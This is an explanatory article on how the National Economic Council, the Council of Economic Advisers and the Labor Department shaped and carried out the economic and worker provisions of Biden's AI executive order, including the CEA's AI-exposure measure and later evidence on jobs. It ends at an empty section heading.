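# The National Economic Council and the economic provisions of Biden's AI executive order (Executive Order 14110)

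## Who drafted the order and where the National Economic Council fitted in

Executive Order 14110 was the Biden administration's main policy on artificial intelligence (AI). President Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order set rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models and included provisions on workers, competition and small businesses. Several White House offices with economic duties helped write it or carry it out.

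An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It binds them within existing law, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (2023). Section 13 sets out the standard limits. Agencies had to stay within their legal powers and the money Congress had given them, and nobody outside the government could sue to enforce the order. To bind private companies, Biden needed authority from a statute. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden encouraged them to act rather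 than directing them.

The order set out eight principles and gave each a section of tasks: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The shortest deadlines were 30 days, and the National Science Foundation had 540 days to set up four new research institutes. An official who briefed reporters before the signing gave a narrower range of 90 to 365 days, according to an Associated Press report published in Fortune.

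The National Economic Council (NEC) is the White House office that coordinates economic policy. Its director holds the title Assistant to the President for Economic Policy, and the order refers to the office only by that title. Lael Brainard was the director when Biden signed the order. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), a separate office, provides the president with economic analysis. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Arati Prabhakar led, advises the president on science and technology. Other parts of the government, such as the Labor Department and the Small Business Administration, run programmes for workers and small firms.

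### The drafting

Almost everything on record about the drafting comes from the officials who took part, from their colleagues, or from people who later hired them.

Biden reportedly pushed for the order himself. In April 2023 aides gave him a lesson in AI that included a demonstration of ChatGPT and fake images of himself and his dog, a White House official told Landers and Barr (2023) for *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*. Over the following months he questioned technology executives and civil-society advocates, and his Cabinet and his science advisory council each discussed AI at two meetings. On 26 October he and his aides went through the order in the Oval Office. The meeting was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune.

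Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led the work. The clearest source for this is *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025), in which Common Sense Media, a nonprofit organisation on children and media, announced that it had hired him. The announcement credits him with a government-wide effort that produced both the order and an earlier set of voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. An employer has reason to praise a new executive, but the order supports the claim because it gave the holder of Reed's post several of the central coordinating jobs. Reed was to chair the new White House AI Council, convene a task force on hiring AI specialists and, with the national security adviser, oversee the writing of a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

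The influence of Prabhakar's office, OSTP, is clearer in the order's text than in accounts of how the order was drafted. OSTP had earlier published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems. Elizabeth Kelly, an NEC aide who discussed the order on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in late 2023, said its eight principles flow directly from the Blueprint and other founding documents. Biden also drew on the Blueprint for the minimum safeguards that agencies had to apply to their own use of AI, and he assigned the OSTP director several tasks, including a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA. These provisions are good evidence of the office's influence, but they don't show what Prabhakar herself argued for.

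Kelly's name recurs on the economic side. She is a lawyer who worked in the Obama administration and helped build a financial technology company before returning to government. At the NEC she was a special assistant to the president for economic policy. She told the podcast's host that she led the White House's work on financial regulation and much of its work on the domestic and economic effects of technology, including AI.

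Early in 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Kelly to direct the new US AI Safety Institute, a body for testing advanced models. The department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, called her "a driving force behind the domestic components" of the order and listed these as competition, privacy, workers and consumers. In the same release, Reed called her a driving force behind the order as a whole, while Brainard called her "a key contributor" to its design and implementation. Kelly described her own role that July at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In the transcript, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she starts to call herself "the" driving force, then changes it to "one of the driving forces".

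An administration official also told TIME that Kelly had worked on the order from the beginning. This adds a little evidence, but the rest of TIME's account of her part in the order is quoted from the press release. All these statements come from the same administration, and most come from a single document written to present a new appointee. They are decent evidence that Kelly handled the economic provisions for the NEC, but they don't show which arguments she won or lost, or which sentences she wrote.

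The Associated Press, ABC News and Commerce Department accounts contain little about Brainard's part. She ran the office where Kelly worked, but her only remarks are in the Commerce Department's release and are about Kelly. None of the three accounts mentions Ben Buchanan, the White House AI adviser, but they are incomplete, so his absence is weak evidence of how much he did.

Outside the White House, the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led the recommendations on national security, Landers and Barr reported for ABC News. They also reported, relying mostly on an Obama aide, that former President Barack Obama met AI company leaders, researchers and members of Congress to inform the administration's approach. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address the harms AI could do to ordinary people. That pressure may help explain why the order has a section on workers,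 although the news reports do not make the connection.

The officials' accounts do not always agree. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him that they could not "move at a normal government pace", but an unnamed official told ABC News that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed. On another point, Zients told ABC that Biden had directed his team to "pull every lever", and Kelly used nearly the same words on the podcast. Because both were repeating a White House phrase, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent recollections would be.

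### The White House AI Council

Section 12 created the White House AI Council to coordinate the work after Biden signed the order. The Council was to coordinate agencies across the government in forming AI policies, communicating them, dealing with industry about them and carrying them out on time. Its role covered AI policy in general as well as the tasks in the order. Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired the Council.

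Besides the chair, Biden named 28 members, each of whom could send a designee. Most ran departments or agencies. The rest were senior White House staff, plus the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Seven of the 28 had mainly economic or budgetary jobs:

- the Assistant to the President for Economic Policy, who is the NEC director
- the chairman of the CEA
- the Treasury Secretary
- the Commerce Secretary
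- the Labor Secretary
- the head of the Small Business Administration
- the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office

That is a quarter of the named membership, and the officials responsible for the worker and small-business provisions sat on the same body as the NEC director. The Federal Trade Commission had no seat, but the chair could invite the heads of independent regulatory agencies to take part. He could also form subgroups of members or their designees, though section 12 did not call for an economic one.

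The order set no timetable for the Council's meetings and required no minutes or public reports, and the participants' accounts of the drafting do not describe what the economic members did there. In July 2024, nine months after the signing, Kelly told the CSIS audience that agencies had not missed a single deadline under the order. If she was right, that speaks well of the coordination, since timely implementation was part of the Council's job. But she did not credit the Council, and she had a stake in the claim because she by then headed an institute with its own deadlines. Meeting a deadline also shows only that an agency delivered something, not that the work was good.

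The AI Council is easy to confuse with the interagency council on the government's own use of AI, which Section 10.1 required the OMB director to convene, with the OSTP director as vice chair. That council's required members were the heads of the major agencies and the director of national intelligence. The NEC director was not listed as a member of that council or of Reed's hiring task force.

### Where the order names the NEC director

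The words "National Economic Council" do not occur in the order. The director's title occurs four times in the Federal Register text:

| Provision | Task | Lead | NEC director's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 9(a)(iii) | A public request for information, within 180 days, on how agencies assess privacy risks | OMB director | Consulted, with the Attorney General and the OSTP director |
| Section 10.2(a) | A plan, within 45 days, of where the government most needed AI specialists and how to hire them faster | OSTP and OMB directors | Consulted, with three other White House advisers |
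| Section 11(a) | Work with allies on AI policy and on an international framework for AI's risks and benefits | Secretary of State | Coordinating, with the national security adviser, the OSTP director and others |
| Section 12(c)(xxii) | Membership of the White House AI Council | Deputy chief of staff for policy | Member |

An official who must act "in consultation with" others has to ask for their views. "In coordination with" usually implies closer joint work, although Biden defined neither phrase in the order. In both cases, someone other than the NEC director was in charge. The director could comment on a privacy questionnaire and a hiring plan, took part in diplomacy, and sat on a 29-member council.

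The provisions with the most economic content do not mention the NEC director. In section 5.3, on competition, Biden gave tasks to the heads of agencies that make AI policy, the Commerce Secretary and the head of the Small Business Administration, and he encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers. In section 6, on workers, he gave tasks mainly to the CEA chairman, the Labor Secretary and the director of the National Science Foundation. The CEA, an office of economists, had to write a report on the labour market, but the NEC had nothing to deliver.

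The Commerce Department's description of Kelly's job suggests that the NEC mattered more than its mentions in the order imply. The department credits her with work on competition and workers, the subjects of sections 5.3 and 6, which do not mention the NEC. It also credits her with work on privacy and with helping to lead talks with allies, and those two subjects do match the table. The NEC director was among those whom the OMB had to consult on privacy, and section 11(a) gave the director a part in the talks with allies. The mentions show who had to do what after 30 October 2023, so they are a poor guide to who shaped the text before then.

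The NEC's role as a coordinating office explains most of the gap. It brings departments to a common position, but has no training programmes to redirect or loan funds to open to small AI firms, so a president who wants those things done will address the Labor Secretary or the Small Business Administration. The order also gives little role to the domestic policy adviser, who has a similar coordinating job and appears only twice, in the hiring plan and on the AI Council. Still, a president can give tasks to a coordinating office. Biden had the national security adviser and Reed jointly oversee the memorandum on military and intelligence AI, and had several agencies send their findings to that adviser. He could also have asked the NEC director to gather the reports on workers or review what agencies had done for competition, but did not.

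The NEC's influence lay mostly in the drafting, and afterwards in whatever its director could achieve by persuasion on the AI Council. That kind of influence depends heavily on particular people, and Kelly, the aide who had spearheaded the economic provisions, was leaving the NEC while other agencies were working on them. Raimondo announced Kelly's move to the Commerce Department early in 2024, before the 180-day deadline at the end of April for the main reports on workers. Kelly's new institute dealt with the safety of the most advanced models.

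### The revocation and the NEC since 2025

Trump revoked the order through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, one item in a long list, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance". The same three advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan "in coordination with" the NEC director, the domestic policy adviser and the OMB director. Trump's aims were opposite to Biden's, but he gave the NEC much the same role, naming it among the offices to work with and putting others in charge.

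By 2026 the NEC was more visible, though how much more it decided is unclear. Its director, Kevin Hassett, said in May that the White House was studying an order requiring developers to prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed in June was milder, asking for a month's access to advanced models before release instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). That same month Axios, in *Inside the White House's AI power center*, described an NEC official, Ryan Baasch, as continuing the work of two departing White House AI advisers, including their push for federal law to override state AI laws. But Axios gave more prominence to the Commerce and Treasury secretaries.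 In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI policy under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, also names the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, as a co-chair, and gives the group 120 days for its work. Later that month Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three officials from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would move to the White House and answer to the OSTP director and the National Cyber Director. Hassett continued to speak for the administration, appearing on two television programmes on 29 November to play down the risks of Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as PBS News reported in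 *Top Trump economic adviser downplays security risk of Huang affair* (2026).

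## The Council of Economic Advisers' report on AI and jobs

In section 6(a)(i) of the order, Biden gave the chairman of the CEA 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to report on AI's effects on the labour market. The CEA responded in two parts. The first was *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a chapter in *The 2024 Economic Report of the President*, which the White House released on 21 March. A longer companion report, *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 10 July.

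In July the CEA described the March analysis as the one the order had directed. If that chapter satisfied the requirement, the CEA met the deadline five weeks early, which fits Kelly's claim that agencies had missed no deadlines. The companion report came ten weeks after the deadline. In it the CEA added results on age, location and union membership, compared its measure with past employment trends, and published the formulas so that others could check them. The aim was to identify in advance the workers AI might displace, so that the government could direct help to them.

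### How the measure works

The CEA started from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of the activities and skills involved in each occupation. O*NET scores 41 broad work activities for each occupation, based on surveys of workers and the judgement of analysts. One score, from 1 to 5, measures how important the activity is to the job. Another, on a seven-point scale, measures how difficult or complex a version of the activity the job requires. On the second scale, for checking compliance with rules, reviewing a form for completeness rates a 1, assessing a complicated insurance claim a 4, and ruling on a complicated motion in court a 6.

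The CEA turned these scores into two numbers for each occupation:

1. It took a list of 16 activities exposed to AI from a 2023 study by Kochhar at the Pew Research Center. They include analysing data, thinking creatively, working with computers and operating vehicles. The other 25 include teaching, negotiating and moving objects.
2. It standardised the importance scores. For each activity, it subtracted the average score across occupations and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. It weighted occupations by the hours that their full-time, full-year workers put in. Without this step, activities that score high in almost every job would count for more.
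3. It averaged the standardised scores for the 16 exposed activities and subtracted the average for the other 25. The result is the occupation's AI exposure.
4. It standardised the difficulty scores in the same way and averaged them over the 16 exposed activities alone. The result is the occupation's AI-related performance requirements.
5. It drew two cut-offs. Occupations above the 75th percentile for exposure, counting each occupation once whatever its size, were highly exposed. Those among them with performance requirements below the median, weighted by hours worked, were "potentially AI-vulnerable".

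With the numbers of activities filled in, the formulas in Appendix A are:

Exposureₒ = (1/16) Σ z(Impᵢₒ) over the exposed activities − (1/25) Σ z(Impᵢₒ) over the others

Performance requirementsₒ = (1/16) Σ z(Levᵢₒ) over the exposed activities

Here *o* is the occupation, *i* is the activity, *Imp* is the activity's importance, *Lev* is its level of difficulty, and *z* marks a standardised score. An exposure of 0 means that, relative to other jobs, the exposed activities matter no more to the job than its other activities do.

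This example of the calculation uses a hypothetical permit clerk and made-up numbers. For simplicity, suppose that O*NET covered only four activities, two of them exposed.

| Activity | Exposed to AI? | Importance: clerk, average, standard deviation | Standardised importance | Standardised difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing information | Yes | 4.0, 3.6, 0.5 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Administrative activities | Yes | 3.4, 3.0, 1.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
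| Moving objects | No | 2.5, 3.0, 1.0 | −0.5 | Not used |
| Resolving conflicts | No | 3.7, 3.0, 0.7 | +1.0 | Not used |

The exposed activities average 0.6 and the others 0.25, so the clerk's exposure is the difference, 0.35. This is above the CEA's cut-off of about 0.25, so the clerk is highly exposed. The difficulty scores average −0.7, well below the median, so the clerk is also potentially vulnerable.

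Now suppose that resolving conflicts had an importance of 4.4. Its standardised score would rise to 2.0 and the clerk's exposure would fall to −0.15. The clerk would no longer count as exposed, despite doing as much AI-exposed work as before. This happens because the measure is relative, and it may help explain some odd results, such as writers and authors being among the 25 least exposed occupations, with a score of −0.50, even though large language models produce text.

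### Who came out as exposed

About 20% of workers were in highly exposed occupations and 10% in potentially vulnerable ones. Neither figure estimates how many jobs AI will change. Exposure scores rise smoothly across occupations, so the shares depend on where the CEA set the cut-off. When it tried the 50th and 90th percentiles instead, the pattern across earnings stayed much the same, which makes the comparisons between groups more reliable than the totals. The White House chapter in March also included a warning that the 10% would not inevitably lose their jobs.

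Electrical engineers and proofreaders had almost equal exposure, at 0.75 and 0.73. But the engineers ranked at the very top of the workforce for difficulty and the proofreaders in the 4th percentile, so only the proofreaders were potentially vulnerable. Across architecture and engineering, 90% of workers were highly exposed and 4% were potentially vulnerable. Vulnerable workers were most concentrated in office support and transport. Occupations with similar difficulty scores could be classified differently. Commercial designers, with a score of 0.02, were counted as vulnerable, while officials who interview applicants for government benefits, with 0.06, were not.

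Appendix D lists the 25 most exposed and the 25 least exposed occupations, and software developers are in neither list. The nearest entry is for the software publishing industry, where 37% of workers were highly exposed and 18% potentially vulnerable. That industry also employs clerks, salespeople and managers, so its figures do not show how the CEA classed developers.

In the March figures, the difficulty score greatly affected how groups compared. Women were only slightly more exposed than men but noticeably more vulnerable, and college graduates were far less vulnerable than people with only a high-school diploma.

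| Workers | Highly exposed | Potentially vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 19% | 9% |
| Women | 20% | 12% |
| White | 20% | 10% |
| Black | 19% | 12% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 11% |
| Asian | 23% | 7% |
| No high-school diploma | 11% | 9% |
| High-school diploma | 17% | 14% |
| Some college | 22% | 14% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 21% | 6% |

Exposure to AI was highest for occupations in the third and fourth earnings deciles, where more than a third of workers were highly exposed. It was also fairly high in the top two deciles, but the work there was mostly difficult. The CEA inferred that AI could widen income inequality if it replaced lower-middle earners and helped top earners.

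Exposure to AI was lowest among workers under 25, many of whom hold service jobs temporarily. Exposure was roughly flat above that age, but vulnerability rose with age, perhaps because fewer older workers have degrees. This worried the CEA because older workers have less time to earn back the cost of retraining.

Exposure varied little between large regions, from 18.5% to 20.5%, but more between local areas. It was highest in the densest places, including parts of Silicon Valley, while vulnerability tended to be higher in rural areas. Only one area, the southern part of Manatee County in Florida, was among the top 25 for both. Of highly exposed workers, 9% were union members, compared with 10% of all wage and salary workers, so collective bargaining would protect relatively few highly exposed workers.

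### From easy work to lost work

The CEA assumed that difficult work costs more to automate, so an employer would use AI to help an engineer but to replace a billing clerk. It found some support for this in the history of computers. Its difficulty score correlated at 0.61 with an older measure of abstract tasks, such as problem-solving and coordination, which economists think computers complemented. The CEA also cited a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, in which most firms adopting AI expected no change in their need for workers. Firms that did expect a change tended to plan for fewer low- and middle-skilled staff and more high-skilled staff.

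There are good reasons for doubt, some of which the CEA raised itself. Employers save more by automating highly paid work, which gives them a motive to try automating the harder jobs. And in a 2023 study of call-centre workers, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI raised productivity most among the least skilled and least experienced. AI might let such workers take on harder tasks instead of replacing them.

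The scale also measures difficulty for people, which is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Programming is demanding work, yet between 2023 and 2024 the best AI score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% to 71.7%, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

Another weakness of the formula for performance requirements is that it gives all 16 activities equal weight, even those that matter little to the job. An office worker who never operates a vehicle, controls a machine or drafts technical plans will tend to score low on all three, which pulls down the average. This may be why judicial law clerks, who do legal research for judges, ranked in the 20th percentile for difficulty and counted as potentially vulnerable, while airline pilots ranked in the 89th.

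The CEA ran four checks against past data:

- **Employment growth.** Vulnerable occupations had grown more slowly than the other two groups for nearly two decades, and late in the 2010s they fell further behind exposed occupations with difficult work. Between 2021 and 2022 all three groups grew roughly in parallel.
- **Industries in 2023.** The CEA compared each industry's job growth in 2023 with its average for 2007–2019. Growth was slightly weaker where more workers were vulnerable, but exposure explained very little of the variation.
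- **Job changes.** Between 2022 and 2023, workers were a little more likely than in 2015–2019 to move into exposed jobs with difficult work, and a little less likely to move into vulnerable ones. The changes were small, and the survey relied on people describing their own occupations.
- **Changing tasks.** From 2007 to 2022 the difficulty of AI-exposed activities rose by almost 0.3 standard deviations in the average job. In the typical vulnerable job it hardly moved.

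These results fit the CEA's label, but most of them would fit the long decline of clerical work under ordinary computers just as well. The slow growth began long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The difficulty of activities outside the AI list rose by a similar amount, so the CEA concluded that AI was probably not the cause, and it acknowledged that it could not separate the effects of AI from those of earlier technology. The checks are decent evidence that demand for these occupations was already weak, but much poorer evidence that AI would displace their workers.

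The CEA did not forecast total employment, because a measure based on existing tasks cannot count the new jobs that a technology creates. It noted that earlier technologies had displaced some workers without reducing overall employment. It also did not predict when any effects would occur.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The best-known later study concerns young workers, the group that the CEA found least exposed. In the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They grouped occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could affect each task. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore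 about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people and had not increased dismissals.

So far, the trouble has appeared among younger workers rather than the older workers the CEA expected to be affected. This doesn't make the CEA's age figures wrong, because they show only which occupations people of each age hold. The CEA gave everyone in an occupation the same score regardless of experience, so it could not have detected an effect that falls on beginners and spares their older colleagues. It inferred its concern for older workers from those figures, and the payroll data give that concern little support.

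Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguished replacement from assistance more directly, using Anthropic's records of whether its Claude model was doing a task or helping someone with it. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automating use. Assistive use had no such association, and it went with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. The data cover one company's product, but they record what people did with AI, whereas the CEA had to guess from the difficulty of the work.

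The results for education are mixed. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formally taught knowledge, which counts against the CEA's view that graduates were safer. But in occupations with few graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extended to workers as old as 30. Experience may therefore give less protection to people without degrees, the group the CEA worried about most.

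It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Excluding technology firms or accounting for interest rates made little difference, but accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation roughly halved the estimate, from 18 to 9 percentage points. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and then declined before ChatGPT appeared, although the later decline went well beyond a return to normal.

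The gap was also much smaller in national data. For 2022 to 2024, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey showed a difference of about 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The 2-point difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. The effect on young office workers therefore looks real, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

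Other researchers have found little effect. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. This is good evidence against mass layoffs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread displacement. The SIEPR figures are weaker evidence on whether beginners are struggling, because people who have never had a job have no previous occupation to record. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review of recent studies, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

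Better government data would help settle whether AI is changing the labour market. The CEA noted in 2024 that no federal administrative source comprehensively tracked individual workers' occupations over several years. Two years later Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, still found federal data too fragmented to answer the question. Surveys often asked firms only whether they used AI, and no data linked their answers to what happened to their workers.

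### The CEA since 2024

In July 2024 the CEA wrote that its predictions "may well be proven wrong" and that it expected to revisit its framework as new data arrived. Under Trump it turned to other questions. In January 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which opens by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution and describing the administration's plans for American dominance. A chapter with a nearly identical opening, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in that April's Economic Report of the President.

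The April chapter briefly reviews other people's research on jobs, including the 2025 version of the payroll study, and describes the evidence as mixed. It mainly argues that cheaper work can raise demand enough to increase employment, as more efficient engines once increased the use of coal. The CEA did not update or replace the 2024 measure in the chapter. It tracked investment, the performance of AI models and their adoption, none of which would identify the workers who might need help.

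## The Labor Department's work on displaced workers, employer guidance and pay

The CEA was to work out whom AI might displace, and the Labor Department, led by Acting Secretary Julie Su, was to examine how the government could help them. In section 6 of the order, Biden told the department to report on support for displaced workers, write principles for employers that use AI, and issue guidance on paying people whose work AI monitors.

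### The report on displaced workers

Section 6(a)(ii) gave the Labor Secretary until 27 April 2024 to send the president a report on how well agencies could support workers who lose their jobs to AI or other new technology. The department had to assess how current and former federal programmes, including unemployment insurance and those under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), could respond. It also had to identify options for further support, including new laws, and work with the Commerce and Education departments to expand training for AI-related occupations.

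Unemployment insurance pays cash benefits to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. States run it within federal rules and fund it mainly through taxes on employers. Claimants need a recent record of work and earnings. The benefits replace part of their lost wages for up to 26 weeks in most states, but do not pay for training.

WIOA is the main federal law on job training. It provides grants to states by formula, and state and local agencies use the money for career advice, help with job searches and training. One of its programmes is for "dislocated workers", mostly people who have lost jobs in layoffs or closures. The Labor Department can also award National Dislocated Worker Grants. These have usually gone to areas that had a specific event, such as a mass layoff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs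 at the Department of Labor* (2026).

This system works best when a factory closes and it is clear who has lost a job. Payroll data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI's effects may look different, since employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing staff. A graduate who can't find a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, and slower hiring across thousands of firms produces no mass layoff. WIOA's youth and adult programmes can still help such people, but benefits for workers who have lost jobs mostly don't reach them.

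The evidence on retraining is mixed. The Labor Department commissioned a large experiment on WIOA's predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act, that randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 local areas to different levels of help. Over the next 30 months, one-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but access to money for training did not raise them further. That may be too short a period to judge training, because people earn less while they study. Results were better for Trade Adjustment Assistance, a more generous programme for workers who lost jobs to imports, which stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), the economist Benjamin Hyman compared similar workers who got or missed this help partly by chance, because some officials who decided applications were more lenient than others. Workers who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten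 years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. A short course paid for with a small grant is unlikely to make up for the loss of a career.

The department apparently finished its report, but no public text has surfaced. On 29 April 2024 the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) that agencies had completed all the 180-day actions on schedule. The announcement credited the department with a report to the president on policy options for displaced workers, according to a tracker kept by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and two other Stanford centres. By the end of May the tracker's compilers had found no evidence beyond the White House's word, and they marked the task "not verifiably implemented". In October the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) again claimed that agencies had finished all their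 actions on time, more than 100 in total. Its summary of the actions for workers covered the principles and the guidance but left out this report.

Keeping the report on displaced workers private did not break the order, which required only that it reach Biden. The order did require his council of science advisers to publish its report on AI in research, and the Labor Secretary to publish the principles for employers. Keeping the displaced workers report private was still a poor choice, because the department had to suggest possible legislation in it, and unpublished suggestions are of little use to the states, unions and members of Congress who might have taken them up.

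### Principles and best practices for employers

Section 6(b)(i) gave the department the same 180 days to "develop and publish" principles and best practices for employers. These had to include specific steps and cover at least job losses and career opportunities, labour standards and job quality, and employers' use of data about workers.

The department missed this deadline. *An Oxymoron or a Road Map?*, in the National Law Review, dates the release of its eight principles to 16 May 2024, almost three weeks late. The best practices, which contained most of the specific steps, followed on 16 October, more than five months late. The White House's claim in April is true only if the department had to develop the principles by the deadline but could publish them later. The same applies to Kelly's statement in July that agencies had not missed a single deadline. Stanford HAI also counted the task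 as done, but it relied on a different document, the department's guide to equal employment opportunity for federal contractors, and noted that the guide did not mention job displacement.

The final document is the Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-Being*. The department drew on input from workers, unions, researchers, employers and AI developers, and held public listening sessions. It called worker empowerment its "North Star" and said workers and their representatives should have a real say in how employers choose, test and use AI. It also said employers with unionized workers should bargain in good faith with the union over AI and electronic monitoring.

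The department also asked employers to:

- tell workers in advance about AI that could significantly affect them, and what data it will collect
- avoid relying solely on AI for decisions such as hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal, and let people appeal to a human
- have such systems independently audited and publish information on the results
- use the least invasive monitoring that serves a legitimate business purpose
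- keep workers' data inside the business unless the workers consent or the law requires disclosure
- train workers before AI displaces them, and move displaced workers to other jobs in the organisation whenever feasible

Some of this goes well beyond federal law, particularly the public audits and the right to appeal. The advice on job losses is thinner, with three recommendations on training, redeployment and work with local job agencies, and none on severance pay or how much warning to give before a layoff. Under the guidance, employers "should" do most of the things listed, but those that profit from AI only "can consider" sharing the gains through higher wages or shorter hours.

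None of the guidance was binding, and the department said an employer could commit to the principles without carrying out any of the best practices. It did not ask employers to report what they had adopted, so the effect is hard to measure. The document was most useful to unions, as a ready-made list of demands, and to employers already inclined to follow it, as a checklist.

On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in late 2023, Kelly said that to give the practices "real teeth", the order pushed agencies to find ways to make adopting them a condition of some federal funding. The text of section 6(b)(ii) in the Federal Register is much weaker. Agency heads "shall consider", in consultation with the Labor Secretary, "encouraging the adoption of these guidelines in their programs", where appropriate and lawful, so an agency could comply by considering the step and deciding against it.

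Her account does show what the White House hoped to do. In April 2024 the White House said agencies were starting to turn the practices into requirements for employers with federal funding, where the law allowed. The order didn't forbid this, but an agency would have needed authority from the statute behind each grant or contract. In October the White House did not mention any such requirement in its list of achievements for workers, and the Department of Labor said only that it was bringing its own operations into line with the practices. The plan to give the practices what Kelly called "teeth" seems not to have been carried out before Trump revoked the order three months later.

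### Pay for monitored work

Biden set no deadline in section 6(b)(iii) for the guidance on pay. The department issued it on 29 April 2024 as a bulletin to the field staff of its Wage and Hour Division, which enforces federal pay law. Looman (2024), the division's administrator, explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* how existing law applies when software tracks time, assigns tasks or sets pay.

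The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay covered workers at least the federal minimum wage for every hour worked, and at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. "Hours worked" includes any time when an employer requires or allows someone to work and knows or has reason to believe that the work is happening, regardless of how productive the person is. Breaks of 20 minutes or less generally count, but a longer break does not if the worker is completely free of duties and has enough time to use it for their own purposes.

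Tracking software often measures something else, such as keystrokes, mouse clicks or presence in front of a webcam. Suppose an insurance clerk earns $20 an hour and works 44 hours in a week. She spends two hours reading paper files and takes six ten-minute breaks. The software detects no typing during those three hours, marks them as idle and sends 41 hours to payroll.

| | Software's record | Correct record |
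| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours worked | 41 | 44 |
| Pay for all hours at $20 | $820 | $880 |
| Extra half rate of $10 for hours over 40 | $10 | $40 |
| Total pay | $830 | $920 |

The employer owes her another $90, since the reading was work and the breaks were short enough to count as work time. It cannot rely on the software's label, because the legal test is whether the employer required or allowed her to work.

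Waiting can cause the same problem. Some hotels use software that sends housekeepers to rooms as guests check out. A housekeeper who must stay nearby for the next assignment, without knowing when it will come, is generally working while she waits. Location tracking can also fail to count working time. If a builder collects tools from headquarters on the way to a site, his working day may begin before his phone reaches the site and the system clocks him in.

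Looman also covered software that changes a worker's pay rate during the week. The employer normally has to divide the week's total earnings by the hours worked to find the regular rate. For example, someone who works 30 hours at $18 and 15 hours at $24 earns $900 before overtime. Dividing by 45 hours gives a regular rate of $20, so the worker is due an extra $10 for each of the five overtime hours, or $950 in total.

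The pay bulletin was the most practical of the department's three products because it dealt with mistakes that investigators could find and employers could correct. But it gave workers no new rights. Biden had asked the department only to make clear that employers must "continue to comply" with the law, and the duties in the bulletin came from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 and its regulations.

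### The case for doing more

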